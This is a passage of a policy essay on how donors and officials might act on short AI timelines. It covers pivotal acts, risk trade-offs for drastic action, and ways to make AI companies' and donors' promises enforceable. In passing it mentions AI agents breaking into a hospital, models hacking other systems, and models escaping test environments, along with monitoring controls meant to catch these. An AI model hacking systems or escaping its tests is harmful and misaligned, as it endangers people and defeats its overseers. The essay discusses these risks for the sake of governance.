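The need to act quickly is usually a weaker reason to skip consultation than it sounds. Even a deadline with a 50% chance of arriving within a year will probably not arrive in the next month, so a month of discussion would do little harm compared with the mistakes it could prevent. But delay can itself cause harm when an attack is already in progress, so someone who learns that AI agents are breaking into a hospital should warn the hospital at once and consult people afterwards.

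Sharing the evidence can also be dangerous. A donor who has learned how to make a pathogen more contagious should not send the details to ten colleagues for comment. They could instead ask one or two trusted experts, or describe the decision without revealing the method.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten companies must all agree to a beneficial pause, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The pause then has about a 40% chance of failing. An assurance contract that needs every frontier company to sign has this weakness, and so does a treaty that needs every major power to ratify it.

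*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many reformers and whistleblowers have acted against the wishes of the people around them and been right. Frances Haugen would have achieved little by asking Meta's managers whether to leak the company's research. But she also took the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so she went against her employer without relying only on her own judgment.

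The historical record may also be a poor guide to steps that cannot be undone. A society can learn from a hundred failed experiments if each does limited damage, and one success may make up for all of them, but this reasoning does not apply to an experiment that could kill everyone.

### Emergency measures and "pivotal acts"

Some people who expect catastrophe soon have discussed measures far more drastic than grants or campaigns. Yudkowsky popularised the term "pivotal act" for an act that would change the world enough to prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one will build the dangerous system later, so the first developer to control a powerful AI would have to use it to stop all the others. His example was a system that destroys the world's advanced AI chips, though he said he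 was not proposing this, only illustrating roughly how much power the task would need.

Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a developer that means to shut down its rivals by force gives them a reason to fear it, hide their work and hurry, and makes it harder for its own staff and partners to trust it. He thought that if the world had to stop some AI projects, many people and institutions could do so together. For example, a developer could show governments what its systems can do and leave them to make and enforce the rules.

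The two disagree mainly about whether governments would act in time. The events of 2026 partly support both, since governments began to respond to AI incidents but did not limit what companies may train.

Yudkowsky's argument does not justify sabotage or threats by a rich person, and he has said that violence by individuals would not help. A pivotal act has to stop every developer for good, and no individual has the means to do that. Sabotaging the leading company, like a pause by one company alone, would delay frontier development only until a rival caught up. It would also give governments a reason to treat everyone worried about AI as a security threat, and companies a reason to keep outside evaluators away. An officeholder who exceeded their legal powers would set a precedent for successors with worse aims.

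### Gambles that pay only if time is short

Coercion and law-breaking look best to someone who is sure transformative AI is close, because most of the harm they do comes later. Suppose a drastic act would lower the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points if transformative AI arrived within two years. If it arrived later, the act would raise the risk by two points, because the public and officials would have stopped listening to people who warned about AI. Someone who puts a 30% chance on early arrival should expect the act to raise the risk by half a point. They should expect it to lower the risk only if they put that chance above 40%.

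The drastic act should also be compared with a lawful project, not with doing nothing. If the lawful project would lower the risk by one point whether or not transformative AI arrives early, the drastic act is better only if the chance of early arrival is above 60%. Few forecasters were that confident in late 2026, even after METR's report on Anthropic. The people most likely to go ahead would be those who expect transformative AI soonest and have the most faith in the plan, and they are also the most likely to have overestimated the chance of early arrival and how well the plan would work.

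These numbers are invented, and a larger benefit would lower the thresholds. But nobody has tried such a plan, so the benefit is usually its most speculative part, while prison sentences and lost trust are predictable.

Some legal actions carry a similar risk. A celebrity who announces that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027 may get a lot of attention, but if the prediction is wrong, they will find it much harder to get people to listen in 2028. They could avoid this by giving a probability and saying what would change their mind.

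A donor who spends a whole fortune in two years is also betting on a short timeline, but if they are wrong, they mostly lose their own money. Gambling with other people's money or trust is much harder to defend. Sam Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Some charities later returned his donations to the bankruptcy estate, so the fraud hurt the causes he had funded as well as his customers.

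### The cost of delay

People who agree about all of this may still disagree about the goal. Most actions a worried donor might take to slow AI are based on the assumption that delay is good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, challenges this by comparing superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die, and a safe superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases, so each year of delay means the deaths of people it could have saved.

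Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and would live for 1,400 years if superintelligence arrived safely. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. He does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk, since in reality people can also wait while researchers make AI safer.

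The same way of counting can support a delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year improves the average person's chance of living to benefit from it as long as the risk falls below about 9.3%. If an extra year or two would reduce the risk greatly, as Amodei expects, the wait would easily be worth it. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

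The calculation counts only people alive now. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, if future generations count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left this perspective out and that finding the best date overall would require considering other factors too.

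Readers also objected that people care about more than how long they live. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said they wanted their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who was 58 and expected to be among the people at risk, called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

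A donor who pushes for speed or delay is therefore choosing between people with different interests. In a rich country, a five-year delay would mean that about three in ten 80-year-olds, but hardly any 30-year-olds, would die before they could benefit. Parents of small children might be more willing to wait than someone with a terminal illness. No donor can claim to speak for all of them, and most of these people have never told anyone what they would choose.

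Masks and safety research can lower the risk without slowing AI down, so people on both sides of this dispute have reason to welcome them. A forced slowdown imposes burdens on people who might refuse them, so a donor should ask a government to require one rather than try to force one alone. Polls offer some support for asking, since most Americans want to slow AI without stopping it, but they are little evidence of what people in other countries want.

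### Openness, reversibility, consultation and legality

Nobody has a formula for weighing democratic control against a possible catastrophe, but the work of Reich, Saunders-Hastings and Bostrom supports some practical tests that a donor or officeholder can apply in days.

Openness means telling the public who is paying, how much, for what and on what conditions. Reich told Stanford News in about 2018 that more than 90% of the roughly 100,000 private foundations in the United States had no website. In his conversation with Carver, he criticised Jeff Bezos for using Instagram to announce $10 billion for climate projects without explaining how he would choose them. A donor to AI safety could publish each grant within a week, along with any AI shares they own, but leave out details that would help an attacker or the name of a whistleblower who needs protection.

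A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. A two-year fellowship ends by itself, and Congress can give a new law an expiry date. A new frontier AI company is much harder to undo, as the founders of OpenAI discovered. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even reversible steps can do some harm, since they waste money if opponents keep undoing them.

Consultation is useful only if the donor asks people who might say no. Before a large or irreversible step, the donor could ask some of the people it would affect and two independent experts, at least one of whom disagrees with the donor about timelines. Before asking, the donor should decide what answer would make them call off the step. Lechterman would also give the people affected some continuing oversight, for example through seats on the board that approves the grants.

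The action should at least be legal, because laws are one of the existing institutions that can stop the most optimistic person from deciding for everyone. People have sometimes been right to break unjust laws, but they usually did so openly and bore the consequences themselves. Secret sabotage of an AI company would put other people at risk without giving them a say. An action can also be legal and still fail every other test. For example, a billionaire can in many cases lawfully pay for a hidden campaign, which leaves voters without the information they need to judge it.

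## How can promises be made to hold?

A donor who acts openly and legally may still get nothing if the other side breaks its word. Companies promise to test their models, candidates promise to vote for audits, and billionaires promise to pay for new institutes. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute says the real test of a promise to serve the public comes when keeping it "becomes costly".

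Donors cannot bind politicians with money. In the United States, a donor and a candidate both commit a crime if they trade a donation for an explicit promise to vote a certain way. The donor can only ask for a public statement that voters and reporters can bring up later. Companies and donors can make promises that a court will enforce, but they usually don't make them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property only for its intended charitable purpose. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense and that Microsoft had helped them. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he wanted Altman removed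 and $150 billion in damages, nearly 4,000 times his gift.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the three claims, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, so he had known for years that it was changing.

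Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that no binding agreement required it to remain a pure nonprofit and that it needed billions of dollars for computing power. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified at the trial, said the for-profit arm had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to the charge that the charity lost money, but it doesn't address whether the charity changed its purpose.

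Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and that would probably win him only a chance to argue the rest of his case.

A signed gift agreement could have prevented much of this dispute by barring OpenAI from certain uses of the money and requiring it to give Musk formal notice before changing its structure. He would then have known exactly when his time limit for suing began.

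### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

Once a donor has given money to a US charity, the money belongs to the charity. If the charity misuses it, the donor often cannot sue, and enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation paid for nursing scholarships at the University of Bridgeport and sued when the university closed its nursing school. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court ruled that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to enforce its conditions.

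Some states give donors more power to enforce their gifts. In 2001 a New York appeals court let the widow of Brinkley Smithers sue a hospital over his $10 million gift for treating alcoholism. Many states also let a person who sets up a formal charitable trust sue to enforce it. California law lets anyone with a contractual interest in the charity's assets, or a right to get them back, sue, so a donor there can greatly improve their position by writing such a right into the gift.

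Attorneys general also have more time to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, while Musk had three for his main claim. But attorneys general have few staff for this work. In a 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, the states that answered had a combined total of about 355 full-time employees overseeing charities. Most attorneys general are also elected, and may prefer a settlement to a long fight with a large local employer.

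OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 shows how much attorneys general can get when they act early. OpenAI needed to know that California and Delaware would not oppose its plan, so the two states could bargain before it went ahead. The terms they secured included the OpenAI Foundation's powers over the company's directors and releases. California also got OpenAI to commit to staying in the state. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the nonprofit's stake in the company at 26%.

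These terms are worth far more than anything Musk won in court. They still leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement, because they do not specify a level of danger at which it must stop. If OpenAI broke the terms, a donor could send evidence to the attorneys general but could not make them sue. Before the deal, more than 50 California nonprofits had pressed their attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A donor could pay for the lawyers and accountants that such a group needs.

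### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of either their wealth or their Anthropic shares; reports differ. The difference is probably small because most of their wealth is in the company. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven were worth about $141 billion at $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's public offering (Anthropic, 2026). 80% of that is about $113 billion, though some of the holdings are options, which the founders must pay to exercise.

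On 18 October, Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which may give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the company's value when it listed, 5% was worth about $75 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* estimates that the fund, the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations will together devote about a fifth of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

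| Promise | Who decides | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| The founders will give away 80% | Each founder | Probably nothing until a founder transfers shares or signs an agreement with a charity |
| The fund will get 5% of the company's shares | Stockholders have to approve; Anthropic then controls the fund | The transfer, though the shares go to a company that Anthropic owns |
| The fund will get 2% more for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value | The board | Nothing, since the board may decline |
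| The fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political gifts | Anthropic | Its public statement, unless the fund's rules include it |
| Anthropic will publish a report on its public benefit | Anthropic | Delaware law requires a report to stockholders at least every two years |

The founders' pledge, as reported, names neither a charity nor a date. Courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money because of it, but nobody has an obvious right to sue over a pledge to give to charity in general. The founders could fix this by moving some of their shares to an independent foundation now. They would lose little control over Anthropic, because most of their voting power comes from a separate special share.

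The fund is a limited liability company. This makes it flexible, but Anthropic might later redirect the shares or take them back unless the fund's rules prevent this. In October, Anthropic said it would describe those rules in the coming months. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic had also not said when the fund would pay out or whether the fund's stake would have a cap. A charity with outside trustees would be less flexible, but an attorney general could protect its assets.

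Anthropic has at least limited the fund's use as a means of control. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, that the fund's shares carry no votes. Employees, however, receive special votes on some matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders and shareholders can also remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, but only if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders consent, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

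A rich outsider has one way to challenge Anthropic's directors, which is to buy shares and sue. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation may sue directors who fail to weigh the public benefit, and in a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. But Delaware law protects directors who inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). A shareholder would therefore probably lose unless the directors had ignored the mission altogether.

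### How donors kept earlier pledges

The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is morally, not legally, binding. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, which criticizes concentrated wealth, followed the Americans who signed in the first year. It found that, of those still alive, only Laura and John Arnold had already given away enough to fulfill the pledge. Most of the others who were still billionaires had become much richer.

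The other living signatories have not broken their word, because they can still leave the money in their wills. But for a cause with a two-year deadline, a bequest that comes later is no better than a broken promise. Anyone relying on money from Anthropic's founders should ask for the date and amount of the first payment, and focus less on the final percentage.

A sincere donor can also run short of money. In 1997 Ted Turner promised $1 billion to support the United Nations over ten years, mostly from his shares in Time Warner. The shares collapsed after the company merged with AOL, and Turner took several years longer to pay. A charity that has hired staff because a donor pledged AI shares faces the same danger. It could ask the donor to sell enough shares at the start to cover its first two years.

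### Voluntary safety promises

AI companies have often made safety promises that nobody could enforce. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had obtained so far on keeping superintelligent systems under control. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received that share. By then OpenAI had broken up the team. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that promise in February 2026.

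Companies kept other promises better. From July 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half, and companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. The scores partly reflect openness, since some companies may have had good security that they did not describe.

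The latest such promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The single page commits each company to four measures:

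- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise.

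The wording could also let a company with weak controls pass, as long as those controls worked as designed. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A stronger version would have auditors also judge whether the controls are good enough for the model, and publish their conclusions.

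The accord may still do some good, since OpenAI cited it when it let outside assessors in. Companies could also become legally liable for the promises they made in it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Both kinds of case are easier when the promise is precise, because a court can more easily judge whether a company admitted an auditor before a certain date than whether it kept a promise to "make our models safe".

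State law could enforce these promises more directly. A company that copied the accord's four measures into the safety plan it publishes under California law would risk a fine for ignoring them. It could still change the plan, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

### Ways to bind a company or a donor

The simplest protection is a written condition that two strangers would interpret in the same way. It should specify what the recipient must do and by when, who will judge whether they did it, and what happens if they didn't. For example, "Report every escape from a test environment to the evaluator within 72 hours" is clear enough, while "Use this money responsibly" is too open to interpretation.

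A donor who pays in stages can stop paying if the recipient breaks its promises, without having to sue. In 2006 Buffett promised the Gates Foundation shares worth about $31 billion, in yearly instalments with three conditions. Bill or Melinda Gates had to stay active in running the foundation, it had to keep its charitable status, and each year it had to spend all of his latest gift plus 5% of its other assets. He kept paying for nearly two decades. The spending condition would suit a donor who fears that a foundation will save the money until it is too late.

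Paying in stages protects the donor but leaves the recipient exposed if the donor loses interest or goes bankrupt. An irrevocable transfer removes most of that risk, because the donor gives up the money at the start. The donor can combine the two by paying everything into escrow, where a neutral third party holds the money and releases it only when the agreed conditions are met. Escrow suits simple yes-or-no conditions. Independent trustees are better for conditions that require judgement, but the donor should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome decision.

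All these arrangements depend on someone finding out what the recipient has done. An outside auditor needs access to records, a fee that does not depend on the result, and the right to report that the recipient withheld something. A law can also bind companies that never wanted the donor's money, and a court can order them to stop breaking it. But legislators can repeal the law, and officials may not enforce it.

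### A $100 million gift with a safety condition

Suppose a donor wants to give $100 million over two years to a nonprofit laboratory that trains large models to study how they misbehave. Its budget is $50 million a year. The donor worries that it might train a dangerous model before it can protect it from theft. A lawyer could build the agreement around these terms:

1. The donor irrevocably transfers the full $100 million to a separate charity with three independent trustees.
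2. The laboratory agrees not to start any training run above a stated amount of computing power until an outside evaluator has confirmed in writing that it has fixed every serious security flaw the evaluator found.
3. The trustees pay $10 million at signing and $15 million every four months, but only after the evaluator certifies that the laboratory has kept its promise and opened its computing records.
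4. If the evaluator refuses, payments stop at once and an arbitrator has 30 days to decide whether the laboratory broke the agreement.
5. If it did, all the unpaid money goes to a second charity that the agreement names.
6. The promise also covers any subsidiary, partner or successor that uses the laboratory's staff or models, and the laboratory must give 60 days' notice before changing its structure.
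7. The donor, the trustees and the second charity each have a contractual right to sue.

Musk had to go to court to get anything. Here the trustees keep the money until they have a certificate, so a delay hurts the laboratory and not the donor. The second charity has a reason to watch closely because it gets the $90 million if the laboratory loses it. This also gives it a reason to make false accusations, so the evaluator and arbitrator decide whether the laboratory has broken its promise. Sending lost money to another charity also helps with tax, because the donor could lose the deduction if there were a real chance of getting the money back.

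The main weakness is that each payment leaves the laboratory with less to lose. The donor could hold back half the gift until the end, paying $10 million at signing, $5 million each after four and eight months, $10 million each after 12, 16 and 20 months, and $50 million after 24 months. The table shows how much the laboratory would lose by breaking its promise just after each payment.

| Latest payment | Equal instalments | Half held until the end |
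|---|---|---|
| At signing | $90 million | $90 million |
| After 8 months | $60 million | $80 million |
| After 12 months | $45 million | $70 million |
| After 20 months | $15 million | $50 million |
| After 24 months | Nothing | Nothing |

Holding back half the money leaves the laboratory with a full year's budget still at stake after 20 months, but that money pays for no research in the meantime. If the deadline has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the last payment, due in two years, has only a 25% chance of coming in time to be useful. Leaders who share that forecast would value a $50 million last payment at about $12.5 million at signing, so they would also care less about losing it.

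### How the agreement could still fail

A gift of $100 million is far too small to restrain a frontier company. OpenAI earns that much in less than 18 hours, so it would lose more by delaying a popular model for a day than by giving up the entire gift. Only the companies and their owners have enough money to fund a penalty large enough to deter them. Anthropic, for example, could place its Public Benefit Fund under outside trustees and promise the fund another 1% of the company's shares each time an evaluator found that the company had broken a stated safety rule. At Anthropic's value when it listed, each breach would cost about $15 billion.

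Even a large penalty comes after the breach, and stopping the next payment will not recover a model that thieves copied during a forbidden training run. The donor could ask a court to halt the run, but the trustees would first have to learn of it, and a run might finish between two inspections. Giving the trustees continuous access to the computing records would help more than a bigger penalty.

The laboratory could also follow the agreement's wording but defeat its purpose. With better methods, it might train an equally dangerous model while staying under the agreed limit on computing power. The trustees could let the evaluator lower the limit as methods improve, but the laboratory might then refuse to sign because it could not know the terms in advance.

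A serious dispute could outlast the two-year deadline. Arbitration within 30 days works only if both sides cooperate and the loser does not challenge the result in court. Musk's lawsuit took about 21 months to reach a verdict, which did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. If the donor sued in the second month, a case of that length would end just before the two years were up.

Finally, someone else may offer to replace the money. An investor who wanted the forbidden model could pay the laboratory more than the $45 million it stood to lose after a year, and the laboratory might then break the agreement. The second charity would receive $45 million for other safety work, but the laboratory would still have its model.
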